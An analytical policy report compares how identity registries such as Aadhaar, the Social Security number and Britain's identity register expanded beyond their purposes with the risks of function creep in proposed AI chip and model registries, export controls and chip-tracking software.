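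Opponents asked the Supreme Court of India (2018) to strike down the bank and tax requirements and much of the Act. They argued that gathering so much personal information in one place itself violated privacy, because the state could use it to affect every part of a person's life. The court ruled on 26 September 2018, by four votes to one. It applied a test from its ruling a year earlier that privacy is a fundamental right. Under that test, any restriction on privacy needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim, and means proportionate to that aim.

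The tax requirement passed the test, as Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act* explains. The phone requirement failed because it rested on a departmental circular with no law behind it. The bank requirement failed because treating every account holder as a possible money launderer was disproportionate. The court also cut the time authorities could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months.

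*India's Biometric ID System Registered 1 Billion People* (Laursen, 2018) reported on the day of the judgment that private companies would have to find another way to track their customers. Parliament restored some of their access in July 2019. It deleted what was left of Section 57, but it let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar for customers who volunteered it and gave the government power to approve other users by rule.

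| Use of Aadhaar | What the court did in 2018 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefits | Upheld it | Continued |
| Tax returns and tax numbers | Upheld it | Remained compulsory |
| Bank accounts | Struck down the compulsory link | Parliament allowed voluntary use in 2019 |
| Mobile phones | Struck down the compulsory link | Parliament allowed voluntary use in 2019 |
| Private companies, under a contract | Struck it down | The government gained power to approve companies in 2019 and widened the grounds in 2025 |
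| Disclosure for national security | Struck down the clause as written and wanted a judge involved | Parliament required a more senior official in 2019, but no judge |

IndiaSpend's *Host of private companies, organisations shut out of Aadhaar* reports that the court wanted a judicial officer, such as a sitting High Court judge, to approve each disclosure made on national-security grounds. Parliament responded by raising the rank of the civil servant who could order a disclosure, but did not require a judicial officer's approval.

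In January 2025 the government issued rules that let private companies apply to check customers' identities through Aadhaar for services in the public interest, and gave e-commerce, travel, hospitality and health care as examples. A new official app, fully released in January 2026, lets people share selected details from their record with a hotel or another business. The main difference from 2017 is that customers can refuse and use another document, though how free they are to do so in practice depends on how much slower the alternative is.

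The 2019 amendment and the 2025 rules were public, so neither is a clear case of function creep in Koops's sense. But India created the number for welfare payments, and its use is once again spreading through private business.

### A British register that ended early

Britain's *Identity Cards Act 2006* set up a National Identity Register for residents aged 16 and over. The Act "confined" the register to two purposes. One was to give people a convenient way to prove facts about themselves. The other was to let those facts be verified wherever the public interest required it, which the Act defined by five grounds:

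- national security
- preventing or detecting crime
- immigration control
- preventing unauthorised work
- efficient and effective public services

Each entry could include a person's names, date of birth, nationality, photograph, fingerprints, and all past and present addresses. It could also include a record of each time someone had received information from the entry. Someone who used the card at a hospital and then at a bank might have left a record of both visits in a government database.

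The register's purposes were so broad that it could have expanded greatly without exceeding them. *Identity Cards Bill Receives Royal Assent*, an official notice reprinted by the lawyers' association LCCSA, lists promoting the scheme "across the public and private sectors" among the tasks of the agency that would run it. Registration would become compulsory after a further Act of Parliament, according to the notice.

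Parliament never passed that Act. A new coalition government took office in May 2010 and abolished the scheme, effective 21 January 2011. The repealing law gave ministers two months to destroy everything in the register. In February 2011 officials wiped and shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes. Only about 15,000 people had received cards, and hardly any other service depended on the data, so the government could end the scheme without disrupting anyone's pension or bank account. By 2011 neither India nor the United States could have done the same with so little disruption.

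The idea returned in September 2025, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a digital ID that people would need to prove their right to work. The government dropped the compulsory element in January 2026 after protests from privacy campaigners. No one had been given an ID by May, but the government was preparing a bill and the possible uses had grown to include gym memberships and parcel collections, as Computer Weekly's *King's Speech paves the way for digital ID* reports.

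Andy Burnham scrapped the UK's digital ID scheme on becoming prime minister in July 2026. His spokesperson said the time and resources would go where they were "most needed, such as helping with the cost of living", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) reports that the scheme would have cost an estimated £1.8 billion over three years and that nearly 3 million people had signed a petition against it.

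Digital identity checks are still in use. In September, Burt (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* that certified checks by private companies were close to becoming mandatory, while debate over a government digital wallet continued.

### How one use led to the next

A shared number makes it much easier to combine databases. In 1937 the Fred Smiths of New York were said to have formed an association because creditors, courts and even friends kept confusing them. Two agencies with only names in their files would struggle to match the right Fred Smith, but with a shared number the match takes one lookup. If n databases use the same number, officials can pair them in

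n(n − 1) / 2

ways. Five databases make 10 pairs, 10 make 45 and 20 make 190. The tenth agency to adopt the number makes a single decision about its own forms, yet it creates nine new pairs. This helps to explain how a series of modest changes can transform a system without anyone noticing. The British register would have gone a step further, because an entry could also list the numbers on a person's other official documents.

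Compulsory enrolment makes the Social Security number worth adopting for other agencies. In 1936 the Social Security Board told the Post Office that no law required workers to apply, so that workers could return the forms without a stamp. At the same time it was asking the Treasury to make applications compulsory, and within a month it had both free postage and compulsory applications. Congress later used tax law to require numbers for children, in 1986 for dependants over five, in 1988 for those aged two or more, and in 1990 for those aged one or more. Most American parents now request a number when they register a birth, so any agency that adopts it can expect almost everyone to have one.

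The British Act would have enrolled people through documents they already needed. Ministers could designate a type of official document, such as the passport, and everyone who applied for one would then have to join the register. People could have avoided enrolling by going without the document, but without a passport they would have had to give up foreign travel.

Once everybody has a number, other organisations can easily put it to new uses. The Social Security Board first chose a code containing letters, but switched to digits because most other agencies and many companies had machines that could not read letters. This was sensible in 1935, and it also let other organisations adopt the number with the equipment they had. Bulk searches similarly made SAVE easier to use. A state that once had to look people up one by one could now upload its voter roll as a file.

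Errors in a registry mostly harm people other than the agency that keeps it. A Texas voter whose Social Security record was out of date had 30 days to find proof of citizenship, while the agency that kept the record lost nothing. If an agency had to pay for each false match, it would have a reason to check first whether the data was good enough.

If an existing law is worded broadly enough, a government can expand a registry's use without passing a new one. Britain's fifth ground, efficient and effective public services, could have covered almost anything a government does. India's Section 57 covered any purpose under a law or a contract. In the United States, DHS (2026) based its argument to the Supreme Court on Section 1373 of the immigration code, a 1996 provision that requires officials to answer other agencies' questions about a person's status "for any purpose authorized by law". That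 clause was not part of the law that created either database. A narrow founding law can therefore fail to limit a registry if another law is broad enough.

The British Act also let ministers add new kinds of information to the register by order. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the order, but they could only accept or reject it, which is less scrutiny than a bill receives.

Emergencies can make people accept a use of a registry that they had previously refused. In 1939 Britain set up a wartime register for conscription, security and food rationing. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using it, and people had to keep their identity cards until 1952, almost seven years after the war ended.

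*Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Naarttijärvi, Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a longer sequence in Sweden. A law of the early 1970s allowed the police to tap the phones of suspected foreign terrorists whom Sweden could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. Official committees in 1988 and 1989 rejected any extension of this power to the wider public. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London, a 2007 law extended it anyway, and the government cited the old law as proof that the measure was not new.

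Naarttijärvi also found that safeguards can weaken while the purpose stays the same, and calls these changes "safeguard rollbacks". In 2008 Sweden let its signals intelligence agency search internet cables, but barred the police from directing the searches. In 2013 the police gained that power, but they could not receive intelligence on matters already under criminal investigation. In 2019 the government removed that limit because it was impractical. Such changes are technical and attract little attention, so someone watching only for new purposes would miss them.

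The Swedish case concerns surveillance powers, not a registry. Emergencies also explain little of the growth in the uses of Aadhaar and the Social Security number. Most of it came in ordinary years, when officials wanted to solve routine problems such as tax evasion.

### The case for later uses

Many of those problems were real, and reusing the number sometimes solved them. Before 1987, an American taxpayer could claim a deduction for a child by writing down a name. Divorced parents could both claim the same child, and some taxpayers invented children. When the 1986 law first required Social Security numbers for dependants over the age of five, tax returns listed about seven million fewer dependants. Congress had debated the change and passed it openly, and honest families had to do little more than fill in a form.

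India's government made a similar argument for linking Aadhaar to tax. It told the courts that it had found more than a million duplicate or fraudulent tax numbers, which people could use to hide income. A number tied to fingerprints is harder to duplicate, and the court accepted this as a good enough reason to link the two.

Defenders of reuse can also point out that a government barred from reusing records has to ask people for the same information repeatedly and protect many databases. No legislature can foresee every good use of a registry when it creates one. If the public can vote out a government that goes too far, as British voters could in 2010, it may be reasonable to let each generation decide how to use the registry.

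Homeland Security Newswire's *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal* defends the expanded SAVE as one more tool for election officials, within the limits of state and federal law, and says it has contributed to useful audits of voter rolls in Utah, Georgia and an Arizona county. But voter checks that help a county can still leave behind a national database that nobody voted for, and the same article asks whether Americans are comfortable with the federal government building a citizenship database at all.

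The benefits are also uncertain, even for a registry's original purpose. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran a large randomised trial in the Indian state of Jharkhand, where the government had begun to require people to pass an Aadhaar fingerprint check before collecting subsidised food. The checks alone did not reduce the amount of food that went missing, but they cut food benefits by about 10 per cent for households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card.

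The American tax rule and the voter checks differed partly in the data they relied on. The tax rule needed each number to belong to one real person, which the Social Security Administration had always tried to ensure, while the voter checks used citizenship records that the agency had never had a reason to keep up to date. The government went ahead with the checks in 2025 despite the agency's warning. A legislature considering a new use for a registry could ask the registry's keeper, before voting, whether the entries are accurate enough for that use.

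## Could a registry of chips or models drift in the same way?

Identity numbers spread because almost everyone had one and other organisations could easily adopt them. A chip registry would be just as easy to reuse, but most people would never appear in it unless the law began to cover very small groups of chips. There have already been several steps towards wider tracking, in Nvidia's software and in American export rules.

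### How chip owners differ from people with identity numbers

Most entries in a chip registry would name one of a fairly small number of companies. Malaysia, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling, has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 had begun operating by November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). By comparison, Aadhaar had nearly a billion entries by 2016.

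Chip companies can also defend themselves in ways that welfare claimants cannot. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort to keep the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies priority in buying AI chips, out of the annual defence package. Eastland quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, accusing the company of spending $5 million on lobbying against it. That influence did not last, and a year later, after the Megaspeed scandal, congressional leaders agreed to put three chip bills into the package.

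A government could probably close a chip registry with as little disruption as Britain caused by shredding its identity register, if it acted before customs offices, banks and insurers came to rely on the entries. People would not need the registry to draw a pension. Chips also become obsolete, whereas people keep their identity numbers for life. OHGOOD, the proposed international database of chip owners, would eventually stop tracking older generations of chips.

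AI developers are less free to stay out of a registry because they cannot work without chips. Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, developers that failed to register a large model would also lose their business customers. Some people would appear in the files too. For example, Egan and Heim's customer checks would record personal details of whoever controls a cloud company's largest customers.

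### Identifiers, compulsion and cheap reuse

A chip's serial number could link records across databases much as a Social Security number does. If customs officers, data centres and cloud companies all recorded it, an official could trace one chip from its import to the customer renting it.

Malaysia shows how collecting one kind of data creates demand for another. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Officials could compare the two figures, but The Vanguard USA cites Tom's Hardware's objection that they cannot tell from power use alone how many chips a building holds. The minister had not said whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, which would make the comparison much more useful. Johari said that if the American authorities wanted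 confirmation, "they can always check with the government", so a record kept under Malaysian law would serve American export controls from the start.

The Congressional Budget Office (2026) found that the Chip Security Act would require companies that help to make, sell or transfer advanced chips to supply information on request, even if they need no export licence. It expected the companies to have the information already and estimated the total cost at less than $214 million, the level at which Congress's rules treat a burden on the private sector as large. The low cost is a good argument for the bill, but it would also do little to discourage officials from asking for more information.

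### Nvidia's tracking software after a year

Nvidia has quickly changed the terms for using Fleet Intelligence, its software that can report where chips are. In December 2025 it presented the software as an optional service to help data centres monitor performance, temperature and power use. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to join the system to become official Nvidia partners. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that by the end of that month Nvidia had made it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, to support American government inspections.

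So an optional maintenance tool became a compulsory aid to American export enforcement within a year. People had discussed using the software against smuggling before its launch, and Nvidia announced the final step publicly, so this was not a clear case of function creep in Koops's sense. But no legislature voted on it, and the customers who now have to install the software had little say. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is only about one in 200 of the AI chips shipped by late 2025.

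### From the owner to the people behind the work

A registry's keeper would often have a sensible reason to ask for more information, because each answer leaves another question open. The owner's name does not show where the chips are, and their location does not show whether they are running in a data centre or stored in a warehouse. If the chips are in use, officials will want to know what they are running, and then for whom.

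| Information added | Question it would answer | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Precise location | Are the chips where the owner says? | A later stage of OHGOOD; Fleet Intelligence |
| Level of use | Are they running or in storage? | A later stage of OHGOOD; Malaysia's plan to collect electricity figures |
| Type of workload | Are they training a model? | OHGOOD's suggested snapshots of weights; an exemption in the American rule of November 2026 |
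| People behind the work | Who benefits from it? | Customer checks under the American rule; customer data that Malaysia is gathering |
| Other equipment | Could someone build an AI computer outside the registry? | A later stage of OHGOOD |

The OHGOOD proposal is unusually explicit about these later stages. It suggests that the registry might eventually cover silicon wafers, lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory, fast storage and network cards. Staff would continually look for gaps in oversight and update the controls. The proposal would reserve the more intrusive measures for large groups of advanced chips, and it says a registry limited to high-end data-centre chips would leave out 99.99974 per cent of all semiconductor chips.

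The Chip Security Act has included scheduled reviews too. According to LegisTrack, a site that summarises bills, the 2025 text requires officials to assess new security mechanisms every year for three years and tell Congress whether they should replace or supplement existing ones. Regular reviews are a reasonable way to keep up with smugglers, but each one gives officials a chance to add requirements. Congress can also refuse additions, as it did when the bill's drafters struck out the study of workload verification.

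The United States extended its export controls to the people who use AI chips without first building a record of where the chips are. The controls began with shipments of chips, and the November 2026 rule added computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. WilmerHale explains that the rule exempts data centres that provide this power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement. So to use the exemption, a company has to tell officials what kind of work the chips do. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for a restricted company.

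The Bureau called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Swedish government used much the same argument in 2007 when it extended its old phone-tapping law. In the Bureau's favour, its purpose was still to keep advanced computing power from Chinese companies, and renting was an obvious way around a ban on buying. But the rule took effect the day it was published, and the public could comment only afterwards.

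Chip rules have also shrunk. Morrison Foerster describes American controls as having expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022, and the November rule abolished the export control on model weights and left high-bandwidth memory out of the new data-centre control. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported in August 2025 that the Chip Security Act would cover even some high-end consumer graphics cards, but the June 2026 text leaves out chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Malaysia will ask only about chips under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Powerful companies pushed for some of these changes, and people listed in identity registries rarely have such support.

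For models, the clearest expansion so far is in China, which required filings for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and for generative AI a year later. The requirement also changed from notifying officials after launch to getting their approval beforehand. A national model registry elsewhere could change in the same way if officials gained the power to reject an entry over a poor test result.

### Should thresholds fall as training becomes more efficient?

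Supporters of a wide registry argue that the amount of computing power that triggers registration has to fall over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a way to pause dangerous training worldwide, uses computing power as a stand-in for risk because officials can measure it before the model exists. But better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and the paper warns that this progress "would soon render any fixed threshold outdated".

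As a remedy, the paper proposes a panel of experts that meets regularly and regulators who can change the threshold quickly. The European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The panel would review broad tests of capability and could lower the threshold accordingly when a model matched an earlier score using less computing power. Because these tests are imprecise, the paper also recommends a large safety margin, which would lower the threshold further.

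Critics reply that a falling threshold will bring in universities, then small firms and finally individuals. A rough calculation shows how soon this could happen. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in three months. Suppose that the threshold starts at 10^25 operations and that the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year. If T is the threshold after y years and n is the number of H100s that could reach it in three months, then

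T = 10^25 / 2^y

n ≈ T / (3.1 × 10^21)

| Years | Threshold | H100s needed for a three-month run | Who might have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3,200 | A large company |
| 5 | 3 × 10^23 | 100 | A university or small firm |
| 10 | 10^22 | 3 | A wealthy hobbyist |

The yearly halving is only an illustration. Faster chips would reduce the numbers in the third column further. On this schedule, the registry would reach the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100s in under eight years.

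A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous even if a student can train it on three chips. But a registry of everyone who owns three chips would begin to resemble an identity register, with a huge number of entries, many of them for individuals. It would also work less well, because honest owners would register but anyone with bad intentions could hide a few chips in an ordinary building.

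The disagreement depends partly on whether a given capability stays equally dangerous. Vaccines, software fixes and other defences may improve enough to make an old danger manageable, so the threshold could stay where it is or rise. It also depends on whether registration still helps when the necessary hardware is common. The OHGOOD proposal accepts that tracking chips might no longer help much if many more people could train dangerous models. Its plan to drop old chips is hard to reconcile with falling thresholds, since better training methods make those chips more capable.

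A registry's founders could reasonably let the threshold fall for a time, but they should also set a floor. Once the threshold reached that floor, the registry would stop expanding and governments would have to deal with the risk another way.

### A test for adjustment and function creep

Legislators could ask four questions about any proposed change to a registry:

1. Does it serve the purpose written in the founding law?
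2. Did the law say in advance what evidence would justify it, and would the opposite evidence reverse it?
3. Does it leave the kinds of information collected, and the kinds of people covered, as they were?
4. Did a body with the power to refuse approve it openly, after considering its effect together with earlier changes?

A change that passes all four tests is an adjustment, while one that fails any of them may still be a good idea but needs a new law. It is function creep if officials make the change without that law and the public has no chance to notice what is changing.

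Lowering a threshold would pass if tests showed that less computing power now produces the same model, and if the law also let the threshold rise. It would fail the third question once private individuals had to register for the first time. The November 2026 export rule served the same purpose as earlier controls, but no law had set out the evidence needed to extend them, and the rule added a new kind of information, about who owns a data centre's customers. Martin reports that Nvidia has urged Congress to pass a law authorising the rule. Fleet Intelligence would fail the first question because Nvidia introduced it for maintenance.

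The fourth question matters most for small changes, like those that turned the Social Security number into a general identifier. A chip registry could grow the same way if one law added locations, another electricity use and a third customers.

### What misuse or a leak could do

A leak could expose trade secrets even if the registry held nothing about a model's design. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, acknowledges in *The Chip Security Act* that patterns in power use could reveal when a company trains its models. If a developer's rented capacity tripled in March and its chips ran at full power until June, a rival could guess when to expect the next model. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, told The Star that most data-centre operators there have confidentiality agreements with their customers. Tan wants a secure reporting system in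 place before operators hand over such information.

A record of locations could also serve as a target list. A spy trying to steal weights would learn which buildings to watch, and a saboteur would learn which power lines to cut. States have some reason to take this risk seriously. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* discusses a working paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that describes a form of deterrence in which rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. The largest sites are already easy to find, so the registry would mainly help attackers find smaller and secret ones.

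Officials could use the information as leverage against a company or researcher they disliked. Under the November rule, the Bureau can write to individual companies to require a licence for sending specified items to certain people or places. This lets it act quickly against a suspected smuggler. But if a registry showed that a foreign laboratory got all its chips from one supplier, the Bureau could also use a single letter to cut off that laboratory because its research had embarrassed the government. OHGOOD's proposed penalties would go further, since organisations that repeatedly broke "broader responsible AI commitments" could lose access to advanced chips worldwide. Those commitments might have nothing to do with keeping a chip's entry accurate.

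Cloud customers would be the easiest group to watch. Nvidia has begun asking its cloud customers to guarantee that restricted companies will not use its chips remotely, according to *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控*, a report in World Journal, a Chinese-language American newspaper. Malaysia's trade ministry is gathering details of data centres' customers, including those based in China. These checks are meant to find companies with particular owners, but they require every customer to explain who owns it. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells AI servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules risk "vilifying an entire region". He also supports safeguards that weed out bad actors, and said he is "all for" the extra work if it gets products to the right people.

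### The dispute over back doors

In the summer of 2025, soon after the United States lifted restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a back door (a hidden way in) or a kill switch (a way for someone else to turn it off). *Nvidia warns of disaster* quotes the regulator as referring to "serious security issues" and claiming American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

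Nvidia denied this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement published in English and Chinese. It wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Its main historical example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government dropped it after fierce opposition from security experts and privacy advocates.

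The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check would have none of these features. The software would use signal delays to place a chip within about 50 miles. It could not read the customer's data or stop the chip from working, and engineers could add it without changing the hardware. The group also quotes Nvidia's statement that optional software "controlled by the user" is not a hardware back door.

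This is a good answer to Nvidia's objection for the delay check, but it is less convincing as a description of the bill. The CAIS Action Fund claims that the text forbids kill switches, but the text says only that the bill does not require them. The software is also no longer optional for foreign neoclouds. The parking-brake comparison would fit Representative Bill Foster's planned bill for 2027 much better, since a chip that had to verify a licence before connecting could lose its permission to work.

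Security specialists have given the Chinese regulator a similar answer, saying that engineers can build location checks without weakening chips or exposing customers' data, according to TRT World. Fleet Intelligence is also open source, so outsiders can look for hidden functions in the published code, though they would still have to confirm that the chips run the same code. Even a clean inspection would not remove Beijing's political objection that an American company, and perhaps the American government, would know where Chinese organisations keep their computers.

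On privacy, the CAIS Action Fund argues that a chip's rough location reveals less than the operating data companies already collect. It also says officials would get no live feed: "The data stays with companies unless there's a problem to report." The first point is sound, but the second leaves out the bill's record clause, which would apply whether or not anyone had reported a problem.

Other critics doubt that foreign buyers will accept American control over their hardware. Kellerman considers a future in which Washington could both track and disable chips, and asks, "Can the rest of the world stomach the risks?" The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, warns that tracking could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive". Supporters answer that officials who cannot track chips will block sales to whole countries instead, which would hurt honest buyers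 more. There is some evidence for this in Malaysia, where most buyers of advanced American chips now need a licence. Rudometkin told Martin that the company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval. So far, though, those customers face both the tracking and the licence requirement.

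## Which legal limits have held, and which have failed?

Most sensitive registries begin with a legal promise about how officials will use them. Some promises have held for decades, while others lasted only until a powerful department wanted the data. The American census has one of the best-documented records of how well such a promise was kept. Like a chip registry, it collects commercial information that regulators and competitors would like to see.

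### The census in two world wars

*Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) traces census confidentiality to efforts to get honest answers from businesses. A 1909 law restricted manufacturers' answers to statistical uses and let only the Census Office's sworn employees read them. Individuals had only a proclamation by President Taft that the census had nothing to do with taxation or army service. During the First World War, officials argued that the proclamation lacked the force of law, and used people's answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft.

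Congress gave individuals' census records legal protection in 1929. When the FBI and military intelligence sought access to them ten years later, the Census Bureau's director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition and the White House dropped the idea. According to Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion*, the administration forced Austin to retire in early 1941, and within days of his appointment the new director, J.C. Capt, was working to remove this protection. Congress removed it in March 1942 through section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which let any federal agency ask the Secretary of Commerce for census records to use in the war.

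The bureau's first disclosures did not depend on the new law. In early 1942 it supplied counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which helped the army force them from their homes on the West Coast. The ban covered only individual answers, so it did not stop the bureau from releasing totals. A chip registry would have the same weakness, since the total for a small town might describe a single data centre.

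The Census Bureau also released names after the Treasury Secretary asked in August 1943 for a list of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that the bureau complied within seven days, which suggested to Seltzer that such requests were routine. The list covered 79 people, according to HeraldNet. The disclosure was legal at the time, but the bureau denied for decades that it had released such details. Anderson and Seltzer found proof of the disclosure in the Commerce Department's files.

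Companies lost their protection too. Three agencies made at least 31 requests for business data in the first three months. They were supposed to send copies to the government's statistical standards office, and when they didn't, its head had to write to all three. Section 1402 lapsed in 1947, and the 1929 rules applied again.

### How prosecutors reached company data

Another law from 1942, the Federal Reports Act, had no expiry date and caused trouble for much longer. Congress wanted to spare companies from filling in the same form twice, so the Act let one agency pass confidential information to another that had the power to collect it, if people could be punished for refusing to supply it. Statistical officials thought this meant sharing between statistical agencies, but the Justice Department argued that its ability to obtain subpoenas qualified it to receive the information.

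The Bureau of Mines collected figures from oil companies on voluntary forms that promised confidentiality. Petrol prices rose sharply during the Suez crisis, and in 1957 the Attorney General asked to see the forms for an antitrust investigation. The bureau's director objected that companies would stop reporting. The director's superiors refused the Attorney General's first request but gave in to the second. Officials responsible for statistical policy concluded that they could not prevent the release, and one of them wrote that the fewer people who knew about the case, the better.

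The Census Bureau had a stricter law and turned away the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating other companies. So the commission demanded the copies of census forms that the companies had kept. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the commission, because the law protected only the copies the government held. Even before the ruling, the census director had complained that some of the largest companies were no longer sending in certain reports. In 1962 Congress made the companies' copies immune from legal process and barred their use as evidence without consent.

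The census rule survived because a statute specified who could read the forms, whereas the Bureau of Mines had little more than a promise printed on its forms. A general trade-secrets law would not have protected the Bureau's data much better. The one in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* punishes officials who disclose company secrets "to any extent not authorized by law", so any other law can authorise the disclosure.

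### The census rules under recent pressure

In 2002 Congress extended confidentiality to all federal statistical agencies. An agency that collects data under a pledge to use it only for statistics may not disclose identifiable entries for any other use without the respondent's informed consent. The older census law remains in force, and OpenJurist's *13 USC 214* gives its penalty for wrongful disclosure as up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both.

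These laws restrict who sees an entry, but many uses can count as "statistical". In August 2026 the Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election* (2026) linked a commercial list of voters to federal records and counted about 24,000 apparent noncitizens among them. The bureau published only rounded totals, and the team did not see names. But Richer (2026), in *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, points out that the bureau had never before investigated alleged voting crimes. An employee quoted in NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026) said that career staff did not do the work and that the team included people affiliated with a think tank aligned with President Trump.

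The next day the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, revised its scientific integrity policy without announcing it. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) found that the new version no longer banned political interference. Congress had not changed any law. NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) explains that two months earlier the department had also banned a technique the bureau had used for decades to keep people from being identified in its figures.

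Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would also keep the chip record. If the limits on that record were set only by departmental policy, the Secretary could remove them just as quickly.

A chip registry cannot copy the census rules unchanged, because catching smugglers is an enforcement purpose that requires using entries against people. The law would have to allow that kind of enforcement and exclude the others, which is harder to police than a ban on all enforcement uses.

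### American gun records

Gun owners have won tighter limits than census respondents. The *Firearms Owners' Protection Act* (1986) barred officials from making any rule that sets up a registry of firearms, their owners or their sales, or that moves dealers' records to a government site. Under the text on FindLaw, officials can still trace a gun in a criminal investigation. They ask the manufacturer which wholesaler bought it, then follow the sales to a dealer, whose records name the buyer. The ban applies to rules and regulations, so Congress could still create a registry by passing a law.

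Background checks on gun buyers created a new set of records. The Brady Act of 1993 required the FBI to destroy its records of approved sales but set no deadline, and the FBI at first kept them for six months to audit the system. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department stopped the FBI from searching these records for the names of detainees, so this limit held in an emergency, unlike the census rules in 1942. In 2004 Congress cut the period to 24 hours.

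Destroying the records quickly makes it harder to recover guns from buyers who should have failed the background check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, studied six months in which the FBI could keep the records for 90 days. The FBI used them to start recovering guns from 235 such buyers. It could not have done so in 228 of these cases if it had destroyed the records the next day.

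The dispute today is mostly about the sales records that gun dealers must send to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) when they close. ATF told Congress in 2021 that it had about 920 million of these records and had scanned more than 90 per cent. Gun-rights groups call this an illegal registry. ATF replies that staff cannot search the scans by a buyer's name and have to page through them. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office accepted the main archive, but found that ATF had broken a spending ban on centralising dealers' records by keeping some on another system. ATF deleted the records on that system.

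The critics have a point about the main archive, because text-recognition software could make much of it searchable. When a law bans a "registry" but allows the same records to be stored together in one building, its effectiveness depends heavily on how officials configure their computers.

### Canada's long-gun registry

A 1995 Canadian law required owners to register rifles and shotguns, but Canada abolished the requirement in 2012. Section 29 of the repealing act ordered officials to destroy all the data collected since 1998 "as soon as feasible", as Administrative Law Matters' *Top court splits 5-4 on gun registry issue* explains. Quebec wanted its share of the data for its own registry. I-CONnect's *Cooperative Federalism Divides the Supreme Court of Canada* says Quebec accepted that the federal parliament could end the scheme, but argued that parliament could not destroy data the two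 governments had gathered together.

Quebec won in a lower court in September 2012 and lost on appeal the following June. The Supreme Court of Canada blocked the appeal ruling while it considered the case, then ruled against Quebec by five votes to four (case file, *Attorney General of Quebec v. Attorney General of Canada, et al*, 2015). The majority held that Parliament's power over criminal law covered the destruction, and all three judges from Quebec dissented.

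Quebec then had to start its registry without the federal records. But a copy of the Quebec data survived because of a separate dispute over access to information. Lawsuits continued for seven years, long enough for a new Parliament to order the Commissioner of Firearms in 2019 to give the copy to the province on request. Britain avoided such a reversal by shredding its small identity register within weeks of closing it.

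### Inspections of chemical plants and nuclear sites

An AI treaty would put foreign inspectors inside companies' data centres, and two existing regimes do something similar. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit commercial plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

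The convention's confidentiality annex starts by limiting collection, so the OPCW may ask for only the minimum information it needs. It grades what it receives by sensitivity and shows it only to staff who need it for their work. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. In a challenge inspection, which one state can demand of another, the host may also use "managed access":

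- covering sensitive equipment and removing papers
- logging off computers
- limiting chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present
- letting inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all

A data centre could adopt most of these measures. Inspectors could count chips and check their signatures with screens off and customers' names hidden.

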